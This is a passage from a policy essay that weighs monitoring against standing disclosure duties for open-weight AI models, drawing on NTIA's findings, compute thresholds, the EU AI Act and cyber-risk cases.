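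This argument is strong against bans but much weaker against duties to provide information. A researcher can still download a model whose developer notified a regulator and wrote a safety report. Reporting is a burden, particularly for small developers, and NTIA acknowledged that compulsory disclosure could be intrusive and expose trade secrets. But a company that can pay for 4 × 10^25 FLOP of compute has the resources to send the government a compute estimate. The safety tests are more expensive and might persuade some companies not to publish their models. That would be a loss if the models were safe, but the rule is meant to discourage companies from publishing unsafe ones.

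Supporters of monitoring also say that evidence of added harm is disputed. In 2024 NTIA found that no model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than information already on the internet. Banning open weights then would have had drawbacks and little apparent benefit.

The evidence has changed since then, especially on cyber risks. NIST's assessment of Zhipu's model and the reported comparison with Mythos Preview show that open models now have serious offensive capabilities. The attack on the South Korean banks shows that criminals use such models, but not how much the DeepSeek model helped. The attacker might have succeeded with a different model or an ordinary hacking tool, so the case doesn't yet show that a ban would have prevented the attack. Cases like this do justify close monitoring and better incident reporting.

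The argument about poor measures has held up best. Biden's order used "tens of billions" of weights to define a dangerous model. Within months Meta released Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion weights but, as NTIA noted, outperforms the older Llama 2 70B on several tests. A law based on the number of weights would have covered the weaker model but not the stronger one. The EU's compute threshold has a similar fault, as DeepSeek-V3 showed.

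Monitoring also requires a way to choose which models to watch. NTIA accepted training compute as a rough first filter and wanted officials to add other measures, such as test results, data and the number of users. On paper, the EU does much the same through designation. But American officials could change an informal list of models in a day, while the Commission has to follow a legal procedure and has not yet designated any models. California's 10^26 threshold is no better in this respect, since it misses the model in the example above, however good that model is at hacking.

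### The case for standing duties

The argument for acting early rests on the fact that nobody can take back published weights. NTIA accepted this and concluded that restrictions work best before a capability first appears in an open model. If regulators wait for proof of harm from open weights, they will therefore miss the period when restrictions are most effective.

Almost every open release is irreversible, and almost none has caused a disaster. Irreversibility alone is therefore a poor reason to stop the release of a translation model, but it does justify testing a very capable model before release, as the EU requires. Yet the EU also lets developers publish without prior approval, so the protection depends on developers testing honestly and fearing the consequences if they don't. An EU regulator that learns of a danger the day after publication can't undo the release any more than an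 American one can. People who want a guarantee against irreversible mistakes should find the AI Act too weak, since only a licensing system would come close to providing one.

Developers also hold much of the evidence, such as how the model behaved before they trained it to refuse requests. Open weights help with monitoring because outsiders can examine them, but outsiders can begin only after release and may need months to find something the developer already knew.

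Voluntary cooperation can fill some of the gap. Leading American companies have good reasons to work with CAISI, including its expertise in classified subjects that their staff cannot study. But careful companies are more likely to volunteer than careless ones, and a duty to answer questions matters most for developers that would rather not answer them. That duty does not have to include a duty to obtain permission. Under NTIA's own plan, the government would have compelled audits where it had the authority.

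NTIA used the term "policymaking runway" for the period between a new ability appearing in closed models and the same ability appearing in open ones. The government would learn from tests of closed models what open models would soon be able to do. According to the House chairs, this period was about five months for one important set of cyber skills. NTIA published its recommendations nine months after Biden's order, and a new federal regulation often takes longer. Unless officials already have a plan and the power to obtain information, they will probably still be deciding what to do when the open model is released. NTIA also warned that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might emerge only after release.

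Defenders of monitoring can reply that five months is enough time to find and fix many software flaws. The June 2026 order sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate that work. Fixing flaws is a good response to cyber risks, though not to biological ones, and it also protects against Chinese models that no American duty would cover.

Better monitoring would therefore include some standing duties. Congress could require developers planning a very large open release to tell CAISI, keep their test records and answer its questions, while leaving them free to publish. The United States would then get the evidence NTIA wanted to collect without the licensing NTIA thought premature. Congress has not passed such a law, so the developer in the example can publish its weights on 1 July without first telling any federal official.
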